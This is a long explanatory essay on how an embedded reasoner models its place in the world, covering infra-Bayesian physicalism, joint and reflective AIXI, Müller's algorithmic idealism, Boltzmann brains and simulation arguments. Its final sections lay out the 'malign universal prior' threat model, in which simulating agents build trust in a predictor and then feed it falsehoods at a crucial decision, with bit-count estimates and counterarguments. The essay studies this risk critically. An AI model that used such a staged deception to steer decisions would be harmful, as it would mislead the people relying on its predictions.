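The designers could instead permanently fix one bridge between physics and the reasoner's experiences, but they would have to be certain how physics produces those experiences. The reasoner could not correct their mistakes, or adapt if damage or an upgrade changed the connection. The reasoner also needs bridges to its own hardware. For example, an AI that examined its circuits might find that one voltage was high whenever it saw red, and it would need a hypothesis about which voltage went with which experience.

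### What should surprise an observer?

AIXI applies the universal prior to whatever produces its inputs. A reasoner could instead apply it to whole universes and discard those that contain no observer, much as Schmidhuber proposed in 2000. The two approaches make different features of our universe surprising.

The laws of physics seem to take at least tens of bits to specify, and perhaps hundreds. A reasoner that applies the prior to its inputs should initially expect something simpler, such as a nearly empty universe. A reasoner that considers only universes with observers should expect more complex laws, because even the shortest program for an observer is probably long. This comparison is not quite fair, because the second reasoner has already used the evidence that an observer exists, and the first will also reject an empty universe once it has seen a few complicated things.

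The laws also give no observer's position a special role. This looks like a coincidence if the universe exists only to supply my inputs. It is less surprising under Hutter's accounting, because simple laws plus a pointer to my position can be shorter than laws centred on me.

It is harder to explain why I find a brain in the world that seems to do my thinking. A program that only had to supply AIXI's inputs could simulate a camera with no computer attached to it. If the universe has to contain the observer, the observer's thinking must happen somewhere in that universe, so finding a brain is no surprise. This argument is weaker for a reasoner like Christiano's, which counts its own thoughts as data, because every program it considers must produce those thoughts too. A reasoner that discards universes without observers also needs a test for whether a universe contains one.

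### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) proposes that a universe contains a reasoner if the universe runs the reasoner's program. With this definition, the theory needs neither AIXI's fixed boundary nor separate bridge hypotheses.

In Filan's interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy illustrates one motive for the approach with an example in which someone throws a towel over an AI's camera and every pixel turns black. The AI could hypothesise that physics works normally until all the pixels are black, and then a constant of nature changes. For AIXI, "all pixels black" is a simple event, so the exception adds few bits to the hypothesis. The exception would take far more bits to write into the laws of physics, because that would require specifying one camera among all the matter in the universe. AIXI also takes its own existence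 for granted, so it cannot favour the theory of evolution for explaining why the reasoner exists.

In Kosoy and Appel's theory, each hypothesis combines beliefs about the physical universe with beliefs about the output of every program. The reasoner cannot work out all these outputs, so it is uncertain about many of them. The two kinds of belief are linked. For example, if someone multiplies two large numbers on a calculator, the digits on the screen depend on the product, so the reasoner can learn the product by reading them.

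The reasoner represents some of its uncertainty with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. If it knows only that the chance of rain is between 20 and 60 per cent, it judges a plan to leave its umbrella at home by the worst case, 60 per cent. An embedded reasoner cannot hold a full description of a universe larger than itself, and a set lets it leave parts of the description open. Kosoy's example is a sequence in which the even bits follow a rule but the odd bits could be anything. A Bayesian who treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses may fail to learn the rule for the even bits if the odd bits don't behave that way.

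### When does a universe run a program?

Kosoy and Appel's answer is that a universe runs a program if the program's output makes a physical difference. A calculation called the bridge transform compares what a hypothesis predicts for each possible output. If the predictions have no physical state in common, the universe certainly runs the program. If they are identical, the reasoner cannot be sure that it does. For one program that outputs 0 or 1, when the reasoner is completely uncertain which, Kosoy and Appel prove that

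lowest probability that the program runs = ½ × sum of |P(state | output 0) − P(state | output 1)|, over all physical states

Suppose a lamp lights with probability 0.9 if a program outputs 1 and 0.2 if the program outputs 0. The probabilities of "lit" differ by 0.7, and so do those of "unlit", so the universe runs the program with probability at least 0.7.

A reasoner that knows its own program can look for itself in the same way. In Kosoy's example, the input is the sight of a red room, and the output determines which arm the reasoner raises. If the hypothesized universe would differ depending on that output, the hypothesis predicts that the reasoner will see a red room.

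The test needs sets of distributions because it checks whether a program's output could change while the physical state stayed the same. If a program has no physical effects and the hypothesis allows every distribution over its two outputs, 0 and 1, then replacing each 0 with a 1 produces another distribution in the set. The physical state therefore does not determine the output, and the program need not be running.

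An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis might give a program's two possible outputs, 0 and 1, a probability of one half each. Replacing each 0 with a 1 gives 1 a probability of one, which contradicts the hypothesis. The test therefore treats the output as something the universe has settled and counts the program as running. It also counts the program as running if the reasoner is certain of the output. In the discussion of the theory, Kosoy remarks that if you ask whether the universe is running 2 + 2, "the answer is always yes".

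The number of copies of a reasoner makes no difference under this test. Kosoy defends this by asking how many copies run on a single computer that calculates every byte twice to catch errors. The reasoner's goals also don't depend on whether something is real or simulated, because they concern only which programs run and what they output.

Kosoy and Appel assume that memory is trustworthy without giving grounds for trusting it, so their theory does not solve the problem of memory that troubled Russell. When the reasoner compares plans, it considers only what its program does in runs that follow from earlier runs in an unbroken sequence, and ignores what a simulated copy with false memories would do. Kosoy and Appel add this rule because a reasoner that can't trust its memory cannot learn.

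### What can such a reasoner want?

The bridge transform can show that a program is running but never that it isn't, because a more detailed description of physics might reveal the program somewhere. So a reasoner that plans for the worst case must assume that any program it dislikes is running, no matter what the reasoner does. Its goals can only favour more programs running, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. For a selfish reasoner, death is the worst possible outcome and extra copies of itself never do harm. A reasoner that cares about others cannot want a simulation of someone suffering to stop.

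Kosoy and Appel admit this is odd, since people can imagine worlds worse than nothing. They suggest that people may not be perfect physicalists, or that the theory may be wrong in some way. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) removes the restriction with a "conservative" bridge transform, built from the possibilities in which as few programs run as the hypothesis permits. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change but expected it to make learning harder, because describing the same universe in more detail would no longer reliably narrow down which programs it runs.

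The original theory also covers only finite sets of states and programs. It does not specify a simplicity prior over its hypotheses, and Kosoy and Appel did not prove a limit on how much a reasoner would lose while learning.

### Can AIXI include itself?

Wyeth and Hutter study a smaller change. Their joint AIXI uses the universal prior to predict its actions and percepts as a single sequence, so the same laws have to explain both. Each action is then evidence for the laws that predicted it.

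This can go wrong even in an environment where every percept repeats the last action. Ordinary AIXI learns such an environment easily because its hypotheses take the actions as given, but joint AIXI's hypotheses must predict the actions too. Wyeth and Hutter show that an adversary could choose a non-computable sequence of actions for which joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match the last action. If they normalise the prior as Solomonoff did, joint AIXI learns every deterministic environment, whatever the actions. They do not know whether this result extends to environments that involve chance, or whether joint AIXI would ever choose a sequence like the adversary's itself.

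Another approach gives AIXI's hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, which answers questions about what programs will probably output, including programs that consult the oracle. The resulting agent is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so those environments can include agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, but it still assumes unlimited computing power. Self-AIXI, a related agent, is uncertain about its own policy as well as its environment, and plans only one step ahead.

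Orseau and Ring went furthest, treating the agent as only some of the bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this seems to capture every problem of being part of the world, but doubt that one can learn much about intelligence from a theory with so few assumptions.

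## Can a shared world be derived from private states alone?

Kosoy and Appel, like Wyeth and Hutter, try to fit the reasoner into the universe it describes. In *Law without law*, the physicist Markus Müller (2019) instead assumes no universe, only the first-person states an observer can be in and a law that gives the probability of each next state. He asks whether such an observer would come to experience an external world. He calls this starting point solipsistic, but he wants to derive a world that other people share. He later named the theory algorithmic idealism.

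### A question that physics leaves open

In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2025) motivates the theory with a story set in 2048. A dying patient has paid a company to scan their brain and simulate them on a computer after their death. The patient asks the doctor, a former physicist, whether they will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor answers that this is not a question, because a human being is here now, a computer will run a program later, and the patient is not uncertain about either. The doctor adds that watching the simulation would not settle the matter, because the simulated person would report having just woken up either way.

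Müller thinks the patient has asked a real question. Physicists normally predict what someone will experience by locating that person in the world, working out how the world will change, and seeing what happens to that person. This method gives no answer if there will be several copies of the person. Suppose a machine made infinitely many copies of someone, each slightly less like the original than the one before. Physicists could describe every copy, but they could not work out from those descriptions which copy's experiences the original should expect.

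A physicalist can reply that some questions have no answer, just as there may be no answer to whether viruses are alive. Müller finds this reply absurd when someone could undergo the experiment and see what happens. However, the story does not refute the doctor, and Müller addresses the theory to people who already think the patient's question has an answer.

### Two postulates

McQueen and Müller (2026), in *Realism about the external world*, state the theory as two postulates:

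1. There is a countably infinite set of self states, which are the patterns that one can be at a given moment. Everything there is to say about a first person at that moment, including their past and future, depends on their self state alone.
2. Someone in self state x will be in another self state y next, and which one it is will be random for them. The chance of y is the probability that a universal method of induction would give it, starting from x.

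A person's self state includes their conscious experience, memories and whatever else they carry unconsciously. It does not include information about the craters on the far side of the Moon unless they have seen a photograph. A patient under anaesthetic still has a self state. Most self states are nothing like a person's.

Müller says, "You are an unembedded pattern." Many philosophers would agree that a person is a pattern, but they would add that some particular brain carries it. Müller drops this addition. On his view, if two brains in different galaxies carry the same pattern, there is no fact about which of them I am, just as there is no fact about whether the number five is the fingers on my left hand or the fingers on my right.

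The probabilities in the second postulate are objective chances, not beliefs. Müller gives the example of an insect crawling over the edge of a table. The insect has a large chance of being in a state of falling next, even if it is too simple to believe anything. A reasoner that uses Solomonoff's method to form beliefs can be wrong about the world. Müller instead treats the method's probabilities as the law of nature, so his theory has no world that they could fail to match.

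Müller chose induction as the law because Solomonoff's predictions converge on those of any computable physics and also cover cases like the patient's. He hopes that successful predictions in ordinary physics would increase our trust in the theory's answers to the stranger questions. But someone who believes in an external world with computable laws would assign the same likelihood to those ordinary observations, so the observations cannot favour Müller's theory over that view.

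### The bit model

Müller's only fully worked-out version of the theory is the bit model, in which self states correspond to finite strings of bits. Someone in state x moves to x0 or x1, and the chance that the next bit is b is its conditional algorithmic probability:

P(b | x) = P(xb) / P(x)

Here P is the universal prior, normalised as Solomonoff proposed. Individual bits have no meaning, and swapping all the 0s and 1s would not change the theory. The exact probabilities depend on the choice of universal machine, so Müller counts a claim as a prediction only if it holds for every choice.

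In the earlier two-law example, a reasoner that had seen ten 1s gave another 1 a probability of 0.992. If those two laws made up the whole prior, in a theory like Müller's 0.992 would be the actual chance of another 1, whether or not anyone calculated it.

Each state in the bit model contains all the states before it, so nobody ever forgets anything. Müller calls this unrealistic and is working on a replacement. The restriction also hides a philosophical problem, which is that Russell's solipsist of the moment could not trust memory. The bit model starts from a single moment too, but it stipulates that the moment contains a complete and accurate record of every earlier one. *Could the physical world be emergent instead of fundamental* (Müller, 2017) presents an earlier version, based on a graph of possible experiences, in which a state could be followed by one that did not contain it. But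 the chance of the next state depended on the whole sequence of past states, so that version also needed a real past.

### When does experience come to match a world?

Müller first proves that regularities tend to last. Suppose a program can check whether a state has some property, such as consisting of at least 90 per cent 1s, and that every state with the property can be followed by another state that has it. If the property has held at every step so far, the chance that it will hold at the next step approaches one as the number of steps grows.

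The main theorem concerns whole worlds. Take a computable world, which may involve chance, and a computable pointer to some growing string of bits inside it, such as a record of the information in a brain. Together they give probabilities to every possible continuation of the string. Call these statistics μ, and let K(μ) be the length of the shortest program that generates them. Then, with probability at least 2^(−K(μ)),

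P(b | x₁…xₙ) − μ(b | x₁…xₙ) → 0 as n grows

With at least this probability, the person's private chances will come to match the world's statistics, so that everything happens to them as if they were in that world.

The proof starts from Solomonoff's theorem that P converges to μ with probability one if μ generates the bits. Because μ is one of the laws in the universal mixture, P gives any event at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. P therefore gives convergence to μ a probability of at least 2^(−K(μ)). Solomonoff assumed that a computable process produces the data. Müller instead assumes that the universal prior produces the data and shows that they may settle into the pattern of a computable process, which he calls "inverse Solomonoff induction".

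A person in this position has good practical reason to talk about an external world. If the world's statistics make it nearly certain that hitting their head against a brick will hurt, they will almost certainly feel the pain, even though the brick is not fundamental.

Hutter guessed that a program for known physics would take about 160,000 bits. The theorem would then guarantee a probability of only 2^(−160,000) of finding oneself in a world like ours. It guarantees a far higher probability for a world in which every bit is a 1, or in which every bit is a coin toss. The true probability for a world like ours could be higher than the guarantee, but the theorem does not show that it is. Müller also does not know whether private chances are certain to settle on some computable statistics.

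Someone who already has a long record of life in a world like ours is in a better position. If the record is typical of that world, the ordinary version of Solomonoff's theorem leads us to expect the chances of what they will experience next to be close to those physics gives. This explains why an orderly life stays orderly, but not why it was orderly in the first place.

The theorem also concerns only the statistics μ, which many different computations can generate. The shortest of these might be one of the worldless programs that a solipsist prefers. Müller accepts that an external world need not have a unique description. He points out that any such computation starts from a simple state and grows more complex, and he compares this starting state to the Big Bang. But most short programs with complex output also develop this way, including those that contain nothing like an expanding universe,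 so the resemblance is weak evidence.

### Does my friend see what I see her see?

Suppose my experience has come to match a world that contains a friend. Part of this world, perhaps her brain, carries a growing string of bits. The world's laws give probabilities for what I will see happen to that string. Müller calls these third-person chances. But the string is also a self state, and the second postulate gives it first-person chances of its own. If I am almost certain to see my friend watching the sun rise tomorrow, is she almost certain to see it rise?

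For someone who believes in a single external world, the two are trivially the same. In Müller's theory, their agreement needs a proof. He shows that, with probability one according to my world's laws,

P₁ₛₜ(y | x′₁…x′ₙ) − P₃ᵣ𝒹(y | x′₁…x′ₙ) → 0 as n grows

where x′ is the friend's string and y is what comes next. The world's laws and the pointer to the friend are computable, so her third-person chances are computable too, and by Solomonoff's theorem the universal prior converges on them. The proof assumes that her string never loses a bit and never stops growing. Real friends forget things and die, so the theorem can apply to them only approximately.

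Agreement also requires my friend's state to be complex enough. Suppose its shortest description takes 1,000 bits, while the laws of my world and the pointer to her take 170,000. A program that prints her state and then only 0s needs little more than 1,000 bits, so it has far more weight than the program for my world. Short programs like this one will then determine the probabilities of her next states, whatever I see happening to her. As her record grows, such programs must get longer, and at some point my world becomes the better explanation of her state. With the illustrative figures from the earlier comparison with a worldless program, my friend and I would share a world only once her record was longer than 650,000 bits.

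Müller calls someone whose first-person and third-person chances differ a "probabilistic zombie". He argues for the condition on complexity but does not prove it formally. He thinks the people we ordinarily meet are complex enough to satisfy it.

### Zombies, changelings and immortality

Müller later changed the word "zombie" to "changeling", because "zombie" suggests someone without any experience. In his example, a computer on your desk in 2178 simulates a world that contains an intelligent being called Charlie, whose state is complex enough for her to share that world. You then place a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to her house. The Charlie on your screen will probably be astonished. But the chances of what Charlie experiences next depend only on her state just before the rabbit appeared, and nothing in that state pointed to a rabbit, so she will probably continue to experience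 a world without one. The being on your screen is still conscious and remembers Charlie's life, but it has reached a state that Charlie had very little chance of reaching.

The convergence theorem describes only the long run and does not determine when the remaining disagreements occur. So even a long and faithful acquaintance with someone cannot guarantee that you will agree at the next moment.

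The theory also has unusual consequences for death. In one of Müller's examples, Bob has a 99 per cent chance of being hit by a meteorite in Alice's world and a 1 per cent chance of being missed. Alice may well see him die, but the second postulate always gives Bob a next state, so his own experience cannot end. In the bit model, Bob survives with all his memories, and Müller thinks this is probably because the model cannot represent forgetting. In his talk slides *Algorithmic idealism*, which share a main title with the 2025 paper, Müller describes a newer model in which everyone wanders forever through all self states and repeatedly restarts life in different universes. In both models, immortality follows from the assumption that there is always a next state, and Müller offers no separate evidence for it.

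He also draws a moral conclusion about simulations. If a simulation runs without outside input, what its inhabitants are likely to experience depends only on a mathematical fact about the program, so starting the simulation does not create them and stopping it does not kill them. Running a simulation full of suffering would harm nobody, just as showing a documentary about a war does not harm the soldiers in it. If programmers interfere or talk to the inhabitants, the programmers' world becomes part of the best explanation of the inhabitants' states, and the programmers' actions can then hurt them. This assumes that self states have their experiences whether or not anything physical carries them. Anyone who thinks a mind needs something physical to run on will take the conclusion as a reason to reject the theory.

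Müller denies that the finished theory is solipsistic. It has no fundamental notion of a person, so there is no exact number of people, and every possible self state exists in the way that numbers do. He calls this "maximally non-solipsistic". But this grants the existence of other minds very easily, since even the self states of people who appear in nobody's world exist. The theorem about friends is a stronger reply to solipsism, because it connects what I see other people go through with what they are likely to go through themselves.

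### Boltzmann brains

Boltzmann brains form by chance from scattered particles and have memories of lives they never had. Some cosmological models predict a universe that lasts forever, or almost forever, and never stops fluctuating. In such a universe, Boltzmann brains with exactly my present experiences would vastly outnumber ordinary observers who have them. A reasoner that counted all these observers equally would conclude it was almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. UDASSA avoids this conclusion by giving such brains less weight.

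The physicist Sean Carroll, whose argument McQueen and Müller summarise, answers that this belief undermines itself. I accept the cosmological model because of what I remember of physics and astronomy. If I am a Boltzmann brain, those memories are false, and I have no reason to accept the model. Carroll calls this "cognitive instability". A cosmologist could go further and reject any model that predicts mostly Boltzmann brains, even if it fits every observation. But the argument shows only that nobody can use the model to support a stable belief that they are a Boltzmann brain, not that the universe will end soon enough to prevent such brains from outnumbering us.

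Müller holds that I am a self state, which the brains of ordinary observers and Boltzmann brains both carry. He therefore rejects the assumption that I am one or the other and don't know which. I can still ask whether my next experiences will be those of someone on a planet or those of a brain dissolving in hot radiation. The probabilities depend only on my state, not on how many brains of each kind exist. Ordinary life on Earth is much more probable because it is the more natural continuation of a state full of orderly memories. If this is right, cosmologists cannot rule out a model by counting its Boltzmann brains.

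Müller supports this with an example in which a universe contains one Bob on a planet and 10⁹⁰ Boltzmann brains in the same state as Bob. Naive counting would make a Boltzmann brain's next experience about 10⁹⁰ times as probable as Bob's. Müller instead compares three pointers. The first follows Bob on his planet. The second scans the universe for any observer that has formed by chance, which is easy to describe but has almost no probability of producing Bob's exact state. The third searches for a chance copy of Bob's exact state, which it is certain to produce, but it must include a full description of that state. Huemer found the same trade-off between broad and narrow hypotheses about brains in vats.

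The table applies this to a record of 10,000,000 bits, with the earlier illustrative figures for the universe, the pointer to Bob and the chance events in his life. It assumes that the bits of a random observer's record are like coin tosses.

| Hypothesis | Length of program | Bits it leaves to chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob on his planet | 170,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,170,000 |
| Any observer formed by chance | 170,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,170,000 |
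| A chance copy of Bob's state | 1,170,040 | 0 | 1,170,040 |

The last row is closer to the first than Müller's argument suggests. The shortest way to describe Bob's state may be to describe his universe, his place in it and the chance events of his life, which takes 1,170,000 bits. The program then needs an instruction for when to stop the record and look for a chance copy. If that instruction takes 40 more bits, Bob's ordinary future is about a trillion times as probable as a Boltzmann brain's. Müller's conclusion still holds, but its strength depends on the length of that instruction. The number of copies still makes no difference, because the bits needed to single out one of 10⁹⁰ copies cancel the advantage of having so many.

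### What are the chances about?

Kelvin McQueen, a philosopher who believes in an external physical world, wrote a 2026 paper with Müller as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly where they disagree. Opponents in such projects usually design an experiment to decide between two theories. No experiment could easily settle this dispute, so McQueen and Müller agreed that the project would succeed if the critic conceded that new arguments had answered an objection, or if the advocate conceded that the theory needed new concepts or revisions.

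McQueen first objects that nothing in the theory can have the chances it describes. The second postulate gives the chance that *you* will be in state y next, but the theory contains only states. He considers two accounts of what "you" could mean, both based on theories that the philosopher Derek Parfit discussed.

According to the Ego Theory, a self exists in addition to its states. The states would then be like empty shells, and selves would jump between them at random. This would give selves a definite number, although Müller's treatment of Boltzmann brains relies on there being no such number. It would also leave some bodies without a self. Suppose a relative's self jumps into the state of a disintegrating Boltzmann brain while you are talking to them. You notice nothing, but the body in front of you no longer has your relative's self and may have none. Or suppose surgeons split a patient's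 brain and each half lives on in its own body. The theory gives the patient about a 50 per cent chance of becoming either one. If a self jumps into one half, the other has none, and nobody could tell which half has the self.

According to the Bundle Theory, a self is a series of suitably connected states. If a machine destroys someone's body and builds a perfect copy elsewhere, there need be no fact about whether that person survived. McQueen argues that Müller cannot use this theory, because the connections between states come from a body's continuous path through space and time, and Müller's states are not in space or time. Similarity between states cannot replace these connections, because your present state has one successor in which you read the next sentence, another in which you reread the first one, and another in which you throw the paper down, and all of them exist. Müller could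 define a self as a chain of the most probable transitions, but then nothing improbable could happen to anyone, and the patient with the divided brain would have no single most probable successor.

Müller replies that the theory does not need selves. He takes the question "What will happen to me next?" as basic and does not try to define "me". In his example, a machine duplicates someone called Alice n times in succession, and the two copies see different things each time. At the end there are 2ⁿ people who remember being Alice. All of them are conscious, so no self has moved into one and left the others without consciousness. But Alice still has a definite chance of becoming each of them, which the Bundle Theory cannot assign.

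Müller also compares the probabilities in his theory to those in quantum mechanics, which physicists use successfully even though they have never agreed on what they mean. Some of Alice's successors will see very unusual things and conclude that the theory is false. Müller answers that Alice is very unlikely to become one of them, and that people who have just won the lottery may also refuse to believe that winning is improbable.

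This last reply depends on the notion of chance that McQueen asked about. After ten duplications there are 1,024 people, all equally real and equally conscious, and no fact singles out one of them as the person Alice became, so it is unclear in what sense the successors with unusual experiences are improbable. A lottery is different because most people do not win. Müller says in the exchange that a chance describes what you should rationally believe about your private future. But an insect has chances without having beliefs, so this account of chance is incomplete.

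Müller accepts that the comparison with quantum mechanics also has a limit. Physicists can repeat a quantum experiment thousands of times and publish the frequencies, but nobody can measure the chance of waking up in a simulation this way, because outsiders would record the same events whatever the chance was. Müller and McQueen agree that the interpretation of the chances needs more work, although Müller does not think the postulates have to change.

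### Would a Boltzmann brain's state give it away?

McQueen's other objection concerns what a self state contains. Müller's solution requires a Boltzmann brain to be in the same state as someone living an ordinary life, so that disintegration would be an unlikely next step. This would be easy to accept if states included only conscious experience, but they must contain much more, because someone in dreamless sleep is still likely to wake up. Müller's insect can carry information about the table's edge without being aware of it. In the same way, the radiation around a Boltzmann brain might already have affected the outer layers of its cortex. Its state would then contain signs of its coming disintegration, which could be the most probable continuation. Müller could define states to exclude such traces, but McQueen thinks this would be ad hoc. States with the traces also exist, and for all I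 know I am in one.

In his reply, Müller argues that most Boltzmann brains carry no such traces. For any two systems A and B, the entropy S, a measure of disorder, satisfies

S(AB) ≤ S(A) + S(B)

The two sides are equal only if A and B contain no information about each other. Almost all chance-formed brains in a given state have maximally disordered surroundings, so neither their conscious nor their unconscious parts contain information about them. If y is what such a brain sees next, its state x does not help to compress y, so P(y | x) is very small. An ordinary brain has developed in contact with its surroundings, so its state helps to predict them.

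Disorder can still be probable even if each disordered future has only a small chance, because there are so many of them. McQueen and Müller note that the argument from entropy gives the right intuition but is not exact. The exact test is whether a short program describes a law for which both the past record and the new experience are typical. A law under which orderly life turns into noise has to specify when the noise begins, and the extra bits needed to do so, like the 40 in Bob's case, make the change improbable.

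Müller agrees that if a brain's unconscious state did contain traces of chaos, the brain could be likely to disintegrate without being able to tell from its conscious thoughts. He compares this to a brain in a vat, whose real situation differs from anything it could infer from its experience, and says that any theory with observers has to allow such cases. Milder surprises, such as the insect falling off the table, are common. Even a future that is easy to compress can be full of surprises, because a simple rule can generate behaviour that nobody foresees without calculating it.

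The reply weakens the argument from counting, because the Boltzmann brains that make up the overwhelming majority carry no traces of their surroundings. But I cannot tell from it whether my own state contains such traces. By Müller's account, I cannot settle this by counting the brains that carry each state, and the second postulate gives chances only for a complete self state, which nobody knows. McQueen and Müller leave open how someone who knows only part of their state should form expectations. One option is to use the universal prior again as a degree of belief about the unknown part, but Müller would then have to defend it as a guide to belief as well as a law of nature.

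## Do simulated and deceptive universes take over the prior?

A reasoner that uses the universal prior to judge its own situation has to give some weight to every computable universe, including those whose inhabitants run simulations. If a program can generate our universe, the inhabitants of another universe can run the same program on their own computer. A pointer could then point to my experiences either in the ordinary world or in their machine.

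One argument that our universe can't be simulated is that some questions about physical systems are undecidable, meaning no program can answer them. *Provability vs. Execution* (2025) replies that such questions limit what anyone can know about a universe. They would prevent a simulation only if computing the universe's next state required answering one of them, and nobody has found a physical process that requires this.

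### One mind at a time

According to Harris's *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2003 that at least one of three things is true: humanity will very probably die out before it can simulate its own history, civilisations that can do this hardly ever do, or we are almost certainly living in a simulation. The philosopher David Chalmers has put the chance that we live in one at about 25 per cent.

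Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, does not take seriously the possibility that we live in a simulation. One of his reasons is that experience may depend on electrical oscillations in living cells, which a computer would represent but not produce. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, replies that a sceptic should still give some credence to the alternatives. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that simulations can be conscious, and a 10 per cent chance that civilisations would run many of them, gets a 1 per cent chance that most beings like us live in one. The dispute about consciousness does not affect Solomonoff's formula, which counts any program that prints the right data, whether or not anyone inside it is conscious.

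Simulating one person for a few minutes would take far less computation than simulating a whole planet for centuries, so simulators might run huge numbers of these small, brief simulations. The person inside would have memories of family and friends who never existed. They would be alone in their world, though this is not quite metaphysical solipsism, because the simulators exist. Schwitzgebel (2024) argues in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* that if we live in a simulation, there is a significant chance that it is small or brief.

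Chalmers answers by counting the people in each kind of simulation. Even if there are a million single-person simulations for every large one, a large one with a billion people contains a thousand times as many people as all the small ones together. He also argues that something has to produce the memories of a person in a small simulation. If I remember a long video call with a friend, something had to produce my friend's side of it, and anything good enough to do so would be close to a simulation of the friend. My friend remembers other people, who would need simulating too. Chalmers still gives at least a 10 per cent chance that, if we live in a simulation, it is a small one. Multiplied by his 25 per cent chance that we live in a simulation, this makes at least 2.5 per cent, more than the 1 per cent that Schwitzgebel gave to all radically sceptical scenarios.

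David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, describes a way to solve the problem of memories. The simulators run the whole Earth once. When someone begins to think about a topic that interests the simulators, such as simulations, they copy that person's state many times and run each copy alone to see what it comes up with. Afterwards they put one copy back and delete the rest. With 100 copies, anyone having such thoughts would have a 99 per cent chance of being in a copy that is about to end.

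Chalmers's head count compares whole populations, but to answer this question I need to know how many people are having experiences like mine. Matolcsi thinks he was probably in a single-person simulation while he wrote about the subject, but puts the chance below 50 per cent when he is on a beach. These estimates depend on his guess about what simulators find interesting.

### Simple universes with agents in them

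Simulators might also want to deceive. Christiano argued in 2016 that agents in simple universes could deliberately control some of the universal prior's predictions, and that the prior is therefore "malign". Mark Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, gives a fuller version of the argument, which has five main steps:

1. A short program can generate a universe with simple laws in which intelligent agents evolve. The prior does not penalise the program for taking a very long time.
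2. The agents discover their laws of physics. They realise that some programs compute their universe and print data from one part of it, and that these programs contribute to the universal prior.
3. They work out which parts a short program would be likely to read, and take control of them. In Xu's example, a program computes our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. People could control its output by moving iron.
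4. The agents simulate other universes to find people who base important decisions on the universal prior. They then write out the data that those people observe, so that the programs reading it predict correctly and keep their weight.
5. At a crucial moment, they write something false to change a decision.

A program for the demon's universe had to specify both the demon and a model of the ordinary world, but Xu's program specifies only the laws and starting state of a simple universe and where in it to read the output. Agents evolve in that universe, simulate us and plan the deception without further instructions. Solomonoff's theorem does not rule out such a deception, because it limits the total error but not when the errors occur.

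The shortest description of my experiences might go through a simpler universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Xu compares this to an awkward programming language in which people have to type every letter ten times. The shortest way to write almost any program in that language is to call up an ordinary language and write the program there.

### What does it cost to find the reasoner?

Xu estimates how many bits it takes to specify the agents by using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Programmers have written the game in as little as 6 bytes. He allows 8 more bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for the instruction to read the output, which makes 16 bytes, or 128 bits. He considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. Nobody knows whether an 8-byte pattern could lead to intelligent life.

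The agents must also find my data among everything they could simulate. If they favour simpler universes, singling out our laws takes them as many bits as it takes the ordinary hypothesis. They can gain an advantage only by ignoring universes and places that don't matter to them. Xu suggests they would care only about people whose universal machine gives the agents' universe an especially short program. Such people might exist in one universe in a million or a billion. The agents would also care only about the one decision in a thousand that is important. These restrictions save at most 40 bits. Cole Wyeth adds in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) that the agents would consider only planets with life. Picking out the Earth takes 78 bits by Hutter's count, so this could save up to 78 more.

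| Size of the agents' program | Cost | Saving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bytes | 80 bits | 118 bits | Agents ahead by 38 bits |
| 16 bytes | 128 bits | 118 bits | Ordinary universe ahead by 10 bits |
| 1,000 bytes | 8,000 bits | 118 bits | Ordinary universe ahead by 7,882 bits |

The savings may overlap, and the agents may find others, so the table cannot settle which side wins, but it does show that a few bytes could decide the outcome. Wyeth also points out that the agents lose their advantage if a short program can define intelligent life directly. Such a program could search our universe for inhabited planets without first evolving agents in another one.

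In a comment that Wyeth quotes, Dai considers simulators whose universe has the same laws as ours. Suppose they build a trillion full-scale copies of the Earth. If pointers specify locations, each copy takes about as many bits to find as the original, so the copies together have about a trillion times its weight, an advantage of about 40 bits. Dai's argument requires that civilisations like ours fairly often build such copies.

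### Could the agents know enough?

The blogger nostalgebraist objects, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), that no program can compute the universal prior. The agents would have influence over that prior, but they live inside a program, so they cannot simulate anyone who uses it. They can only study people who use a computable substitute. Those people would want answers in a reasonable time, so they would favour fast programs. A program that computes a whole universe before it prints anything is very slow, so the agents would have little influence over such a substitute.

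A commenter replied that one of ten experts advising a government can guess how officials decide whom to trust without building a copy of the government. The analogy makes it plausible that the agents have some influence over the prior. But the expert does not have to predict everything the officials will see, whereas a program that reads from the agents' universe loses its weight if the agents predict my data incorrectly.

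The agents would also need a reason to spend so much computing power on strangers. If many groups of agents want different things, their efforts might cancel out, leaving none of them much reason to try. Xu answers that one especially simple universe might outweigh all the others. Alternatively, a hundred equally powerful groups could each act with a probability of 1 per cent, so usually no more than one or two would.

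Each important moment that passes normally also counts against simulators who would have interfered then. Dai replies that simulators can keep restarting their simulations from the latest undisturbed state, so their combined weight need not fall. Wyeth thinks the threat should still fade, though slowly, because a hypothesis must specify when the interference happens, and moments that are easy to specify become rarer over time. He guesses that the universal prior is not malign in practice.

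A speed prior would penalise programs that run whole universes, but *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* argues that this may not be enough. For example, a program can use the hypothesis that aliens keep the Earth as a zoo without computing the aliens' universe. It can instead reason abstractly about how likely the zoo is, and such reasoning may be both short and fast.

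### The argument without the universal prior

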